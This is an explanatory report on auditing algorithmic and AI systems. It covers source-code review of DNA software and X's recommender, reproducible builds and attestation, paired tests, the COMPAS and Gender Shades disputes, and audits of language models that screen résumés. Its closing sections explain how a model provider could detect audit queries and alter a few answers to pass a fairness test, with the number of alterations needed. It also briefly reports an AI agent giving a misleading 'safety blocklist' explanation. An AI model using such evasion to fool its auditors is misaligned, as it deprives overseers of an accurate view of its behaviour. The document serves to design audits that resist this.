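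Reading code and running it suit different faults. CheckFrequencyForRemoval was a deliberate rule with a comment above it explaining what it did, so a competent reader could find it once the court had ordered access. The STRmix developers are probably right that a reader will miss a misplaced sign in a long formula, because it looks much like a correct one. The FST case shows that reading can expose an undisclosed rule, and that someone then has to run the program to find out how much the rule matters. It does not refute the developers' claim about subtle errors.

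Defence experts later reviewed STRmix itself in a New Jersey murder case. Adams had three days in November 2022 to examine version 2.5.11 but could not build a working copy, so he could not confirm that the code he read was the code used in the case. Lemieux (2025), in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, criticised him for not asking the developers for help and gave his opinions minimal weight. A second defence expert, Paul Martin, had problems with version 2.8 and resolved them by contacting the developers. He thought the code of both versions was professional and well written, but he had read only parts of it closely, had not run it and had not been looking for bugs. The judge admitted the STRmix evidence.

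In *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, a defence brief in a criminal case, Lerer (2025) disputes that tests on samples of known composition could establish that the code was sound. He argues that software fails less predictably than a machine. A crane that has lifted 100 pounds will lift 10, but a program that has handled thousands of samples correctly may still fail on the next because of an unusual combination of inputs. DNA software is also hard to test because no single likelihood ratio is objectively correct for a complex mixture. If the program reports 50,000 for a real contributor when its own equations should give 10,000, the result looks like a success. This is one party's argument, but the point about plausible wrong answers applies equally to a hiring score or a credit rating.

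Courts can accept software without any code review. In *United States v. Anderson*, a federal appeals court accepted TrueAllele and denied the defence access to its source code, according to National Law Review's *DNA Software Meets the Daubert Standard According to the Third Circuit* (2026). The court relied on 42 validation studies, a false-positive rate of 0.005%, and similar ratios from five unaffiliated programs. The agreement between programs is the most persuasive evidence in this case, because separate teams are unlikely to make the same coding mistake, though they may share a mistaken assumption. The false-positive rate is less reassuring, because FST's rate did not change when its hidden function was switched on.

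### The code behind X's recommendations

DNA programs are small compared with the systems that run a large online platform. In 2023 X published much of the code that chooses posts for its users' timelines, and in September 2025 it released a major update. Its owner, Elon Musk, had said outsiders would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. In November 2026 Bekavac and Mayer reported their progress on about 615,000 lines of code. At ten lines an hour, one person would need about 30 years to read it all.

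They call their method a backwards walk. They used X's public statements to choose which features to look for, such as paid verification and the use of Grok, X's own language model. They then started at the code that assembles the "For You" timeline and followed each feature upstream, setting aside anything the timeline no longer used. Each search ended either in code they could read or at something missing from the release. They sorted the components into four tiers of inspectability and recorded 13 "dead-ends", where running code depends on something X did not publish.

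| Tier | What the release contains | Example | Dead-ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The rule that drops posts more than 48 hours old from the main ranking | 0 |
| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X uses in production | The 30 weights used in ranking | 3 |
| III: interface only | A call to an outside service or model | The main ranking model | 6 |
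| IV: opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts that get extra chances to appear | 4 |

Following a single post shows how soon the trail runs out. Take a reply by a paying subscriber, which the system is considering for someone who does not follow that subscriber. The code checks that the reply is less than 48 hours old and that the viewer has not already seen it, both of which a reviewer can confirm. It then sends information about the reply to the ranking model, which predicts 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like or a repost. The base score is a weighted sum:

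score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Each *p* is the predicted probability of one kind of engagement, and each *w* is the weight X gives to that kind. The release omits the model that produces the probabilities, and the published weights are all zero. With those weights every post would score zero, so production must use other values. The code then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the author is a stranger to the viewer and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, leaving 56.25% of it. Production may override those two numbers as well.

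The review did establish that the code no longer multiplies the scores of paying subscribers' posts. In 2023 it multiplied them by 4 when shown to followers and by 2 when shown to anyone else. The ranking model still receives the author's verification status, so payment may affect reach, but the release does not show in which direction or by how much.

When X switches Grok's annotations on, they include a label for each post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for metrics and does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer checked this against the code and found no filter, score adjustment or model input that used the label. They also found that the system can log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts it served, together with the viewer's user ID. A code review cannot determine whether any unpublished service reads those logs.

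Checking which code was live prevented some mistakes. The release contained abandoned code from 2023 that referred to 36 settings defined nowhere in the current version. These settings also appeared to be unused. They included filters against posts from "competitor" accounts, which a reviewer who skipped this check might have reported as current practice.

This describes the published code, and X's live system may differ. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository has had only two substantive updates since its first release. In January 2026 X published a separate, rewritten version, which Bekavac and Mayer did not examine. Their main result is a list of precise requests for missing items, and EU law lets approved researchers request non-public data from platforms.

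### What code reveals about a trained model

The most important item missing from X's release is a trained model. Publishing the code that runs it would not have helped much, because that code mostly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers. A hiring model that treats men and women alike and one that rejects every woman can run on the same code with different weights. Nobody can read a rule from billions of weights the way Adams read the 97% rule from FST's code, so auditors have to test a model's behaviour or use specialised methods to examine its internals.

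Adding a language model can make a system harder to review even if the company publishes more code. In X's release, a reviewer can read the filter that removes spam, but Grok decides what counts as spam, and the release does not define the term. A label's name is weak evidence of its meaning. Bekavac and Mayer point to Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, which described certain web addresses as blocked by a "safety blocklist" that included the New York Times and the BBC. Publishing Grok's instructions and weights would help, but the model may label the same post differently on a second run, so an auditor who wants to explain a past decision also needs the one label X stored for that post.

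A reviewer can learn from the training code which data the developer used, which fields it removed and what it rewarded the model for predicting. A company might say that its hiring model predicts job performance, while the training code shows that the model learned to predict which applicants past recruiters had shortlisted. The reviewer can also check whether the applications used to test the model were in its training data, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

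Reviewers should give the same attention to code that filters training data. A seemingly harmless line that discards incomplete applications will remove a larger share of women than men if women more often leave a salary-history field blank. The reviewer can run that line on the original data and count the women and men it removes. The developer of a general-purpose model may claim to have removed weapon-making instructions from the training text. The reviewer can read the filter to see what it searches for and run it on a sample to see what it misses, but neither step establishes what the model learned from the remaining text.

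Code review can be most conclusive when it examines deployment code. Suppose a developer claims that a safety filter checks every answer before a user sees it. The reviewer looks for any route from the model to the user that avoids the filter. There may be one for business customers, or one that sends the answer anyway when the filter takes too long to respond. A single such route refutes the claim, whatever the weights contain. The reviewer can also see from this code which tools an AI agent can use, whether it needs a person's approval to send an email or delete a file, and who can switch off the logging.

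### Matching the reviewed code to the running code

All these findings assume that the company runs the code it showed the reviewer. Adams could not confirm this for STRmix, and no outsider can confirm it for X. Three techniques can reduce this uncertainty, and they work best together.

Programmers write source code, which another program translates into a file that a computer can run. In a reproducible build, anyone who repeats the translation gets the same file, bit for bit. The auditor independently builds the reviewed source and computes a hash of the resulting file, which is a short fingerprint of its contents. If this matches the hash of the company's file, the company's file came from the reviewed source. For this to work, the company has to use a fixed version of every tool and library and remove incidental differences such as the time of the build. The translating program could itself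 be faulty or malicious, so a careful auditor repeats the build with a different one. Taylor and colleagues similarly note that STRmix's results also depend on the Java language, the Windows operating system and the software inside the laboratory's instruments.

Model weights are harder to rebuild. Training a large model again may cost millions of dollars, and small differences in the order of calculations on parallel chips can lead to different weights. Auditors therefore usually have to hash the finished weights and link their test results to that file. The hash identifies the weights but doesn't show how the company produced them.

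A digital signature records approval. The company or auditor uses a secret key to sign the hash of the approved version, and the servers run only code with a valid signature. This stops an engineer from quietly swapping the file, if the engineer cannot use the key or turn off the check. A signature does not improve the code, and FST's laboratory could have signed the version with the hidden function.

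Hardware attestation provides evidence of what software a particular machine has loaded. As the machine starts, a security chip records a hash of each piece of software. The auditor sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number and the record together with a key that the manufacturer built in. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old reply. The auditor then compares the hashes with those of the approved version.

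Attestation depends on trust in the chip's maker and on what the chip records. It covers only the machine being attested, so a company could attest one server and answer its customers from another. It may also miss settings that the program downloads after starting, such as X's 30 ranking weights. A useful scheme would have to record these settings and cover every server that handles users' requests. Without such a scheme, an auditor who can only query an online service has to infer from its answers which model is running.

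### AI models as code reviewers

AI models have made reading code much faster. Bekavac and Mayer used several versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus to analyse X's code, for tasks such as finding where a term was defined and tracing references between files. They then checked every claim about the code themselves against the fixed version. This division of labour is sensible because a person is slow to trace a reference through dozens of files but can confirm in a minute that a given line contains it.

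The same check does not work for claims that something is absent. No single line of code can confirm an AI model's finding that no filter uses the political label, so the reviewer needs an exhaustive search with a conventional tool, and preferably a test showing that changing the label does not change the ranking. An AI model can write that test. It can also build the program, switch off a suspect part and compare thousands of results, so the experiment Matthews and colleagues did on FST would take far less human work today.

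Using AI to review code raises two problems. Confidential code may have to stay on the auditee's premises, in which case the auditor needs a model that runs there instead of an outside AI service. If the auditee is an AI developer, relying on its model to find faults in its code would weaken the auditor's independence. As a precaution, the auditor can also use a model from another company, although models trained on similar material may miss the same mistakes.

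Faster code reading also shifts the bottleneck from finding flaws to repairing them. The Markup reports that two computer scientists who gave evidence for the defence in a TrueAllele case estimated that software has about six flaws per 1,000 lines. That would mean about 1,000 flaws in TrueAllele. The figure is a general average, and most of those flaws might never affect a result. But if an AI reviewer listed half of them in a week, people would still have to confirm each one, decide whether it mattered, write a repair and test it.

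Hurried repairs can introduce new problems. FST's hidden function seems to have been a hurried repair, added during the few months in 2011 when the laboratory was trying to get the program back into use. Once a reported flaw has been repaired, the auditor should therefore repeat the test that exposed it, rerun the earlier tests to see what else has changed, and record the new version's identifier.

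## Algorithmic assessment

Algorithmic assessment means measuring what a system does by giving it inputs, or collecting its real outputs, and analysing the results statistically. Auditors can do this without knowing how the system works, even if they cannot see the code or the system has billions of weights that nobody can read. They have to decide which cases to examine and what to count, and either decision can change the result.

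### Paired inputs

In a paired test, the auditor writes and submits two inputs that are identical except for one attribute. Any consistent difference between the results must come from that attribute, so this is the closest an outsider can get to a controlled experiment.

Suppose the auditor of the hiring model submits 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in whether the first name is a man's or a woman's. The model shortlists both versions in 300 pairs, neither in 640, only the man's in 40 and only the woman's in 20. If the model ignored sex, the 60 split pairs would favour men about as often as women, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would happen by chance about 1% of the time. The estimated advantage for men in shortlisting rate is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 3.5.

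Pairing makes the estimate much more precise. If the auditor had instead submitted 1,000 men's applications and 1,000 unrelated women's applications, and the model had shortlisted the same 34% and 32%, the interval would have run from about −2 to 6 points. Ordinary differences between applicants would have hidden the effect.

Language models may answer differently when given the same input twice, so the auditor should also submit some pairs of identical applications. If the model gives different answers in 60 of 1,000 identical pairs, then 60 split results in the main test, where the paired applications differ only in the applicant's sex, are only noise. If twice as many split results favour the man as favour the woman, that difference still needs an explanation.

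The main source of error is the artificial change. A first name can suggest class, age or religion as well as sex, so the auditor may report the effect of one as the effect of another. The auditor can also miss bias linked to details left unchanged. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) mentions a 2018 report that an internal recruiting tool at Amazon had learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". An auditor who changed only the names would have missed this, because a phrase such as "women's chess club" would have stayed in both copies.

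For the same reason, auditors can learn little from a paired test about how real groups of applicants fare. The hiring model could treat both applicants in every pair the same and still reject far more women than men through its career-gap filter.

### Simulated users, public outputs and donated data

Paired inputs work well when the system judges one document at a time. But a video site or social network responds to months of a user's behaviour, so an auditor who wants to compare users has to create accounts or find existing users.

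Simulated users are programs that behave like people with a chosen history. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) describes an experiment in which Haroon and colleagues trained 100,000 of them on YouTube. Each program watched 100 randomly chosen videos from one of five political positions, and the researchers recorded what YouTube recommended afterwards. They concluded that the recommendations led users, especially right-leaning ones, to ideologically biased and increasingly radical videos.

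Because the researchers controlled the viewing histories, they could show that different histories produced different recommendations. However, they could not control how closely the programs resembled people, who stop watching, search for something else or leave when they dislike a video. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (Bodo, Helberger and colleagues, 2017) argues that nobody can tell whether such an effect extends beyond the artificial profiles without a comparison with real users. A platform may also recognise the programs and change its responses.

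Auditors can also collect what a platform makes public, either by copying its pages or through an interface it provides for other software. This is a good way to find out what is available and how that changes. Meßmer and Degeling cite a study by Murthy, who used YouTube's interface to look for videos linked to the extremist group ISIS. In 2016 such videos were hard to find but still available. By 2020 YouTube appeared to have taken steps against them.

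The main error in this design is that the collected output may not match what any user sees. The interface can return different data from the app, and an automatic collector has no personal history on which the platform can base recommendations. Murthy could not tell whether people with established profiles would have received the same recommendations.

Auditors who see only public outputs also struggle to separate the algorithm's effect from its users' behaviour. Twitter's researchers could do this better than any outsider, because the company had kept a control group off its ranked timeline when it introduced the feature in 2016. They found that ranking amplified mainstream right-wing posts more than mainstream left-wing ones, but the experiment did not show why. Brown and colleagues then collected public posts and found that people interacted more with posts from the mainstream right,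 partly to mock them, which may explain the difference.

Donated data comes from real users, who install a browser plug-in or send in their own records. It shows what these users received, given all their history, but it covers only people who agreed to take part. Before Germany's 2021 election, the DataSkop project collected YouTube recommendations from volunteers recruited through public channels, and it reached some groups much more easily than others.

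Bodo and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with Robin, a plug-in for 1,600 members of an established Dutch survey panel. Panel members could still refuse, and the plug-in did not cover phones. Robin also raised an ethical problem, because the researchers had to monitor people's browsing to study how companies monitored it. They limited Robin to approved websites and built filters to remove passwords, financial details and private correspondence.

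Donated data is also weak evidence of cause. If two donors see different job advertisements, they may also differ in age, location and browsing history, and the auditor cannot hold all of these equal. An auditor who can afford both methods can use simulated users to test whether one factor changes the output, and donated data to check whether the effect occurs among real people.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths threshold

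If the auditor can obtain a company's actual decisions, the simplest thing to compare is how often each group succeeds. The selection rate is the number of people selected divided by the number considered. Suppose the hiring model selects 80 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the gap between the groups is 10 percentage points. The impact ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one:

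impact ratio = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

The 1978 US federal guidelines on employee selection generally treat an impact ratio below four-fifths as evidence that a procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. New York City's law on automated hiring tools also relies on impact ratios.

At first sight, the hiring model falls short. But with another 400 applicants from the same population, the ratio would come out somewhat differently. Statisticians usually calculate the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is

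√(1/80 − 1/200 + 1/60 − 1/200) ≈ 0.138

The 95% interval is exp(ln 0.75 ± 1.96 × 0.138), or about 0.57 to 0.98. The whole interval lies below 1, which is some evidence that the model selects women less often than men. But the interval includes 0.8, so the auditor cannot say whether the true ratio is at least 0.8.

An auditor would need a much larger sample to settle the matter. With 2,000 men and 2,000 women and the same selection rates, the interval would still run from 0.69 to 0.82. The auditor would need about 3,500 of each to bring the upper end below 0.8, and few employers receive that many applications for one kind of job.

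The audit criteria must therefore specify how to treat inconclusive evidence. A small employer will almost never fail if failing requires the whole confidence interval for the ratio of selection rates to lie below 0.8, and it can hardly pass if passing requires the whole interval to lie above 0.8. Even a model that selected 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women would not pass under the second rule, because its interval would be 0.79 to 1.27.

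This uncertainty matters for predictions about future applicants. If the company claims only that women's selection rate last year was at least four-fifths of men's, the claim is false, because the recorded ratio was 0.75.

The ratio and the gap can also give different impressions of the same system. Rates of 2% and 1% give a low ratio of 0.5 but a gap of only one percentage point, while rates of 90% and 80% give a high ratio of 0.89 but a gap of ten points. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. The hiring model rejects 60% of men and 70% of women, a ratio of 0.86, which is above the threshold.

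An auditor also cannot tell from a low ratio alone what caused it. Suppose the 400 applications were for two vacancies, and the model selected 60% of applicants for the first and 20% for the second, regardless of sex. If 100 men and 50 women applied for the first, and 100 men and 150 women for the second, the model would again select 80 men and 60 women in total. An auditor who saw only the totals could not distinguish this from a model that marked women down, so the company should also supply the figures for each vacancy.

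### Labelled cases and the COMPAS dispute

Selection rates do not show whether the decisions were right. To measure that, the auditor needs labelled cases, for which the correct answer is known from another source. The auditor runs the system on these cases, or collects the decisions it has already made about them, and counts the errors in each group.

The best-known dispute over such a test concerns COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, sold it to courts across the United States. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later criminal records. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted anyone arrested again within two years as a reoffender, and treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending.

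| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who received a higher score. For black defendants it was 805 out of 1,795, almost twice the rate for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders who received a low score, was higher for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against black defendants.

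Northpointe answered with the positive predictive value, the share of people with a higher score who did reoffend. This was similar for both groups, so a judge could read a score of 7 in much the same way for defendants in either group. In its reply, ProPublica accepted that the test might look fair to Northpointe's customers, who were mainly judges, but argued that it looked very different to the people it had wrongly classified.

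The two sides were working from the same scores, and neither had made an arithmetical mistake that could explain the disagreement. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the measures had to conflict. Let *p* be the prevalence, which is the share of a group that reoffends. Let PPV be the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then

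FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the program correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, so multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of false flags. Dividing that number by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

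A hypothetical program assesses two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people reoffend, and in group B, 300 do. The program flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

- In group A, it correctly flags 300 people and wrongly flags 200. The false positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%.
- In group B, it correctly flags 180 people and wrongly flags 120. The false positive rate is 120 out of 700, or 17%.

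Someone in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as someone in group B, although the program has the same predictive value (60%) and finds the same share of reoffenders (60%) in both groups. It cannot raise group B's false positive rate to 40% at that predictive value, because it would have to find 140% of group B's reoffenders. It could lower group A's rate to 17% at that predictive value, but it would then find only about 26% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 60% of group B's.

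This conflict arises in any useful program that makes mistakes if prevalence differs between the groups. In the Broward County data, prevalence was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Some critics said that ProPublica should have set its cut-off at 7 instead of 4, but Chouldechova found a substantial imbalance in error rates at that cut-off too.

The labels were less reliable than the arithmetic because they recorded arrests rather than offences. If police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, the recorded prevalence will exaggerate the difference between the groups, and some predictions counted as correct will have predicted policing rather than offending. Matching records by name and date of birth caused further mistakes. ProPublica estimated the error rate at 3.75% from a random sample of 400 cases.

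*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found an error in ProPublica's two-year dataset. The dataset wrongly kept some people who had reoffended but whose two years were not yet up, while excluding people in the same position who had not reoffended. This raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error also changed the predictive values, which Northpointe preferred as a measure, but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, which ProPublica preferred. Those rates are calculated separately among people who did and did not reoffend, so having too many reoffenders in the data does not distort them much.

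### Choosing the measure

An auditor could have used the same table to report that COMPAS was fair or that it was unfair, depending on the measure of fairness. The choice of measure is therefore part of the audit criteria, and the auditor has to justify it.

The best reasons for choosing a measure come from what happens to people after the decision. Chouldechova considers a sentencing policy that gives defendants with a high score the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If the two penalties differ by 12 months, the gap of 0.214 between false positive rates in Broward County means that, among defendants who would not reoffend, black defendants serve on average about 2.6 months longer than white defendants. That difference is a strong reason to compare false positive rates under this policy.

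The case is weaker if a high score leads to help. US federal probation officers use a similar instrument, the PCRA, partly to decide who needs more support. Someone wrongly scored as high-risk may receive a service they didn't need, while someone wrongly scored as low-risk goes without one they needed. Chouldechova argues that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and that an instrument can meet a statistical criterion and still do disproportionate harm because of how people use it.

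The relevant metric for a hiring model also depends on who is using it. A qualified woman wants to know how often the model rejects qualified women, and an employer wants to know how many of the people it shortlists can do the job. A regulator may look at selection rates because it does not trust any definition of "qualified", particularly one based on past managers' ratings. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* cites Raghavan and colleagues (2020), who argue that bias in automated hiring is a social, technical and legal problem that no single metric can resolve.

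That is a good reason to report several measures, but the auditor must still choose which one determines the verdict. The auditor should choose it and write down the reason before seeing any results. An auditor who chooses afterwards from half a dozen respectable measures can probably find one that the client passes.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The COMPAS dispute was about what the numbers meant. An audit of face analysis software at about the same time produced results that were much harder to dispute, and a follow-up a year later recorded how the companies responded.

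*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three services that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold to software developers for classifying a photographed face as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs were of little use because most of the people in them had light skin. In one, IJB-A, only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, of whom 21.3% were darker-skinned women.

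A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. The sex labels were based on names, titles and appearance. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that two categories could not adequately represent transgender people.

In April and May 2017, the overall error rates were 6.3% for Microsoft, 10.0% for Face++ and 12.1% for IBM, any of which a company could have advertised as respectable. All three had error rates below 1% for lighter-skinned men, but their rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%. The test included about 270 darker-skinned women, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 26% for Microsoft's rate, so sampling error cannot explain the gap.

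*Gender Shades* tested whether poor photographs explained the difference in error rates, since the pictures from African parliaments were generally of lower quality. It repeated the analysis with only the South African photographs, which were sharp and consistent and included people with a wide range of skin types. In this subset, Microsoft's service made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

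Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the companies in December 2017, before naming them publicly in February 2018. That August, Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the error rates.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | All faces, 2018 |
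|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% | 8.7% |

All three audited companies had released new versions of their services, which reduced errors most for the group that had previously had the highest error rate, without increasing errors for lighter-skinned men. The two companies not included in the first audit had error rates in 2018 similar to those of the audited companies in 2017.

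This is good evidence that the audit changed the products, though not proof. Companies were not randomly assigned to be audited, and no one knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017, so they may have been improving too. But the timing fits, and IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their new versions. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several competitors at once helped, because each company knew its rivals might fix the problem first.

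Improvement on a published test can also be narrower than it looks. The companies did not have the photographs, but the 2018 paper described the collection in enough detail for someone to rebuild it. IBM tested its new version on its own replica and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. The figures differed mainly because IBM counted only the answers to which its software assigned at least 99% confidence. A developer whose product used every answer would have seen far more mistakes than IBM's figure implied.

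The repairs did not carry over to every use of face recognition. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, many of them on deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces.

Some critics thought that more accurate face recognition was the wrong goal, because it would make police surveillance more effective. In June 2020, during the US protests against police racism, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its software, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a federal law governing it. The audit gave campaigners evidence, but its results were not enough to decide whether the companies should fix these products or withdraw them.

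In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) examined 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms and found that organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems. They chose well-documented cases, so the proportion does not show how often campaigns succeed in general. In one case, Arkansas used an algorithm to cut home care hours for many disabled people, and no state official could explain to one of them why her hours had fallen. The state abandoned the algorithm three years later, after a court ruled against it. The people affected had discovered the problem without a test of error rates, though such a test might have measured it.

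### Auditing language models that read résumés

Auditors now apply the paired design to language models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports an audit of 14 mainstream models released over three years. The researchers varied the race and sex suggested by the applicant's name, as in the earlier résumé experiments on employers. They used 24,024 paired postings for each model, or about 336,000 in all.

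At that scale, sampling error is small. If a model gave different results for the two applications in 10% of the pairs, the margin of error on the difference between groups would be about 0.4 percentage points. The researchers could therefore detect biases too small to find in most employers' records.

In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan reported that language models screening résumés reproduced many of the racial and gender disparities of older hiring software. A later study of 14 models found that the direction of the bias had reversed between generations of models. An employer who relied on the 2024 finding to correct for bias in a newer model could have made matters worse. Averaging over all 14 models would also have been misleading, because biases in opposite directions cancel out. Models that favoured names associated with white people also tended to favour men's names.

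The audit covered the models themselves, not the products that employers buy. An employer's own configuration could increase, remove or reverse the bias, so the employer would have to repeat the paired test on that configuration, and again when the supplier replaced the model.

The auditor of such a product also has to decide which of its outputs to measure. Many recruiters use a language model to summarize candidates, then make up their own minds. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined how these summaries changed with the applicant's name. The factual parts, such as work history, remained stable, and the bias was concentrated in the comments on the candidate's quality.

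An auditor who checked the summaries only for factual accuracy would therefore pass the product, and *Bias in the Tails* warns that a company could deliberately restrict an audit in this way. To measure the evaluative part, the auditor needs people or another model to rate how favourable each comment is without knowing the applicant's name. Those ratings are labels too, and they introduce their own errors. If the raters, like the model, tend to describe a confident woman as abrasive, they may see nothing unusual in the comments.

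## Checking that the answers given to an auditor are genuine

Paired tests, selection rates and error counts rely on the system answering the auditor as it answers everyone else. An auditee that recognises an auditor's queries could answer them differently from ordinary ones, and even a large, well-designed test would then not measure how the system normally behaves.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since rewritten) explains the underlying limit. Suppose the hiring company builds a special interface for auditors, and the auditor has no other view of the model's decisions. If the answers from that interface pass the fairness test, the auditor still can't tell from them whether real applicants get the same treatment. The audit's conclusion is about "the compliance of the interface, not the platform".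 More queries only make the estimate for the interface more precise.

Choosing the questions more cleverly does not help much either. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) considered a company that must keep every answer it gave during the audit but may change how its model answers other questions. They proved that if the model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no way of choosing the questions protects the auditor better than picking them at random, because each answer reveals nothing about the others. Large modern models come close to being this flexible. The auditor therefore needs something that the company does not control or cannot see.

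### Questions with known answers

Changing just a few answers can alter the result of an audit. Suppose the auditor submits 400 applications, half from men and half from women, and compares the shortlisting rates. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point. If the gap between the groups is one point above the permitted maximum, two changed answers can bring it within the limit. If the set includes only 40 women, changing one answer about a woman moves their rate by 2.5 points, so a single change is enough.

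One protection is to include some questions to which the auditor already knows the system's answer, perhaps because an ordinary customer submitted the same application last week. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the probability that at least one of these questions exposes an alteration:

P = 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

Here *n* is the number of questions in the audit, *m* is the number of answers the auditee altered, *k* is the number of questions with known answers, and *q* is the probability that the auditee cannot tell a known-answer question from the rest. The auditee alters the answer to each known-answer question with probability *qm/n*, so it leaves all *k* answers unaltered with probability (1 − *qm/n*)ᵏ.

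Take 400 questions, 20 of them with known answers, and assume that the auditee cannot recognise any of the 20, so *q* = 1.

- If the auditee altered two answers, P = 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%.
- If it altered forty, P = 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

Known-answer questions are therefore good at exposing wholesale alteration and poor at exposing the two changes that settle a close result. To catch two altered answers with 95% probability, the auditor would have to know 311 of the 400 answers in advance, and would then hardly need the audit. (That figure comes from counting the combinations exactly, because the formula is only an approximation when the known answers make up much of the set.)

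The formula also counts any mismatch as proof that the answers were altered, which is reasonable if the auditor knows what the system tells ordinary users. Godinot and colleagues let the auditor use labels from crowd workers too, but those labels record the correct answer, which a model sometimes gets wrong even when its answers haven't been altered. With a language model, the auditor also has to allow for answers that vary from run to run.

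### Hiding the questions in a larger set

The protocol that Godinot and colleagues published in August 2026 leaves the auditee unsure which of its answers will count. For the hiring model it would work like this:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 applications that resemble those of real applicants.
2. The company runs its model on all 2,000 and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the table, which reveals none of the answers but stops the company from changing them later.
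3. The auditor picks 400 applications at random and includes a few with known answers.
4. The auditor fetches the 400 answers by private information retrieval. For each one, it writes a list with a 1 in the position it wants and a 0 everywhere else, encrypts the list and sends it. The company multiplies its table by the encrypted list, which it cannot read. The zeros cancel every answer except the wanted one, and only the auditor can decrypt the result.
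5. The auditor confirms that the answers came from the committed table, calculates the gap between the groups and checks the known answers.

The company never finds out which 400 applications the auditor chose. As in an ordinary audit, the auditor learns only the 400 answers, which matters to a company that regards its model as a trade secret.

A company that wants to be confident of passing now has to make the whole candidate set look fair, and with room to spare, because a random sample may come out worse than the set it came from. Godinot and colleagues prove that the following number of alterations is enough to pass with probability 1 − δ:

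m = (d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

In this formula, *d* is the true gap in the candidate set and ε is the largest gap the rules permit. The smaller group has *n_min* members in the auditor's sample and *N_min* in the candidate set. The square root is the margin between *d* and ε. With 200 women in the sample and a 95% chance of passing, this margin is 21 percentage points, far more than the gap most rules would permit.

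If the true gap is 6 points and the rules permit 5, the company can at most erase the gap, which would put it 5 points below the limit, not 21. To do that, it would have to alter 60 of the 2,000 answers (3%). In the ordinary audit, altering 2 of 400 answers (0.5%) was enough. Twenty known-answer questions would therefore expose the company about 46% of the time instead of 10%.

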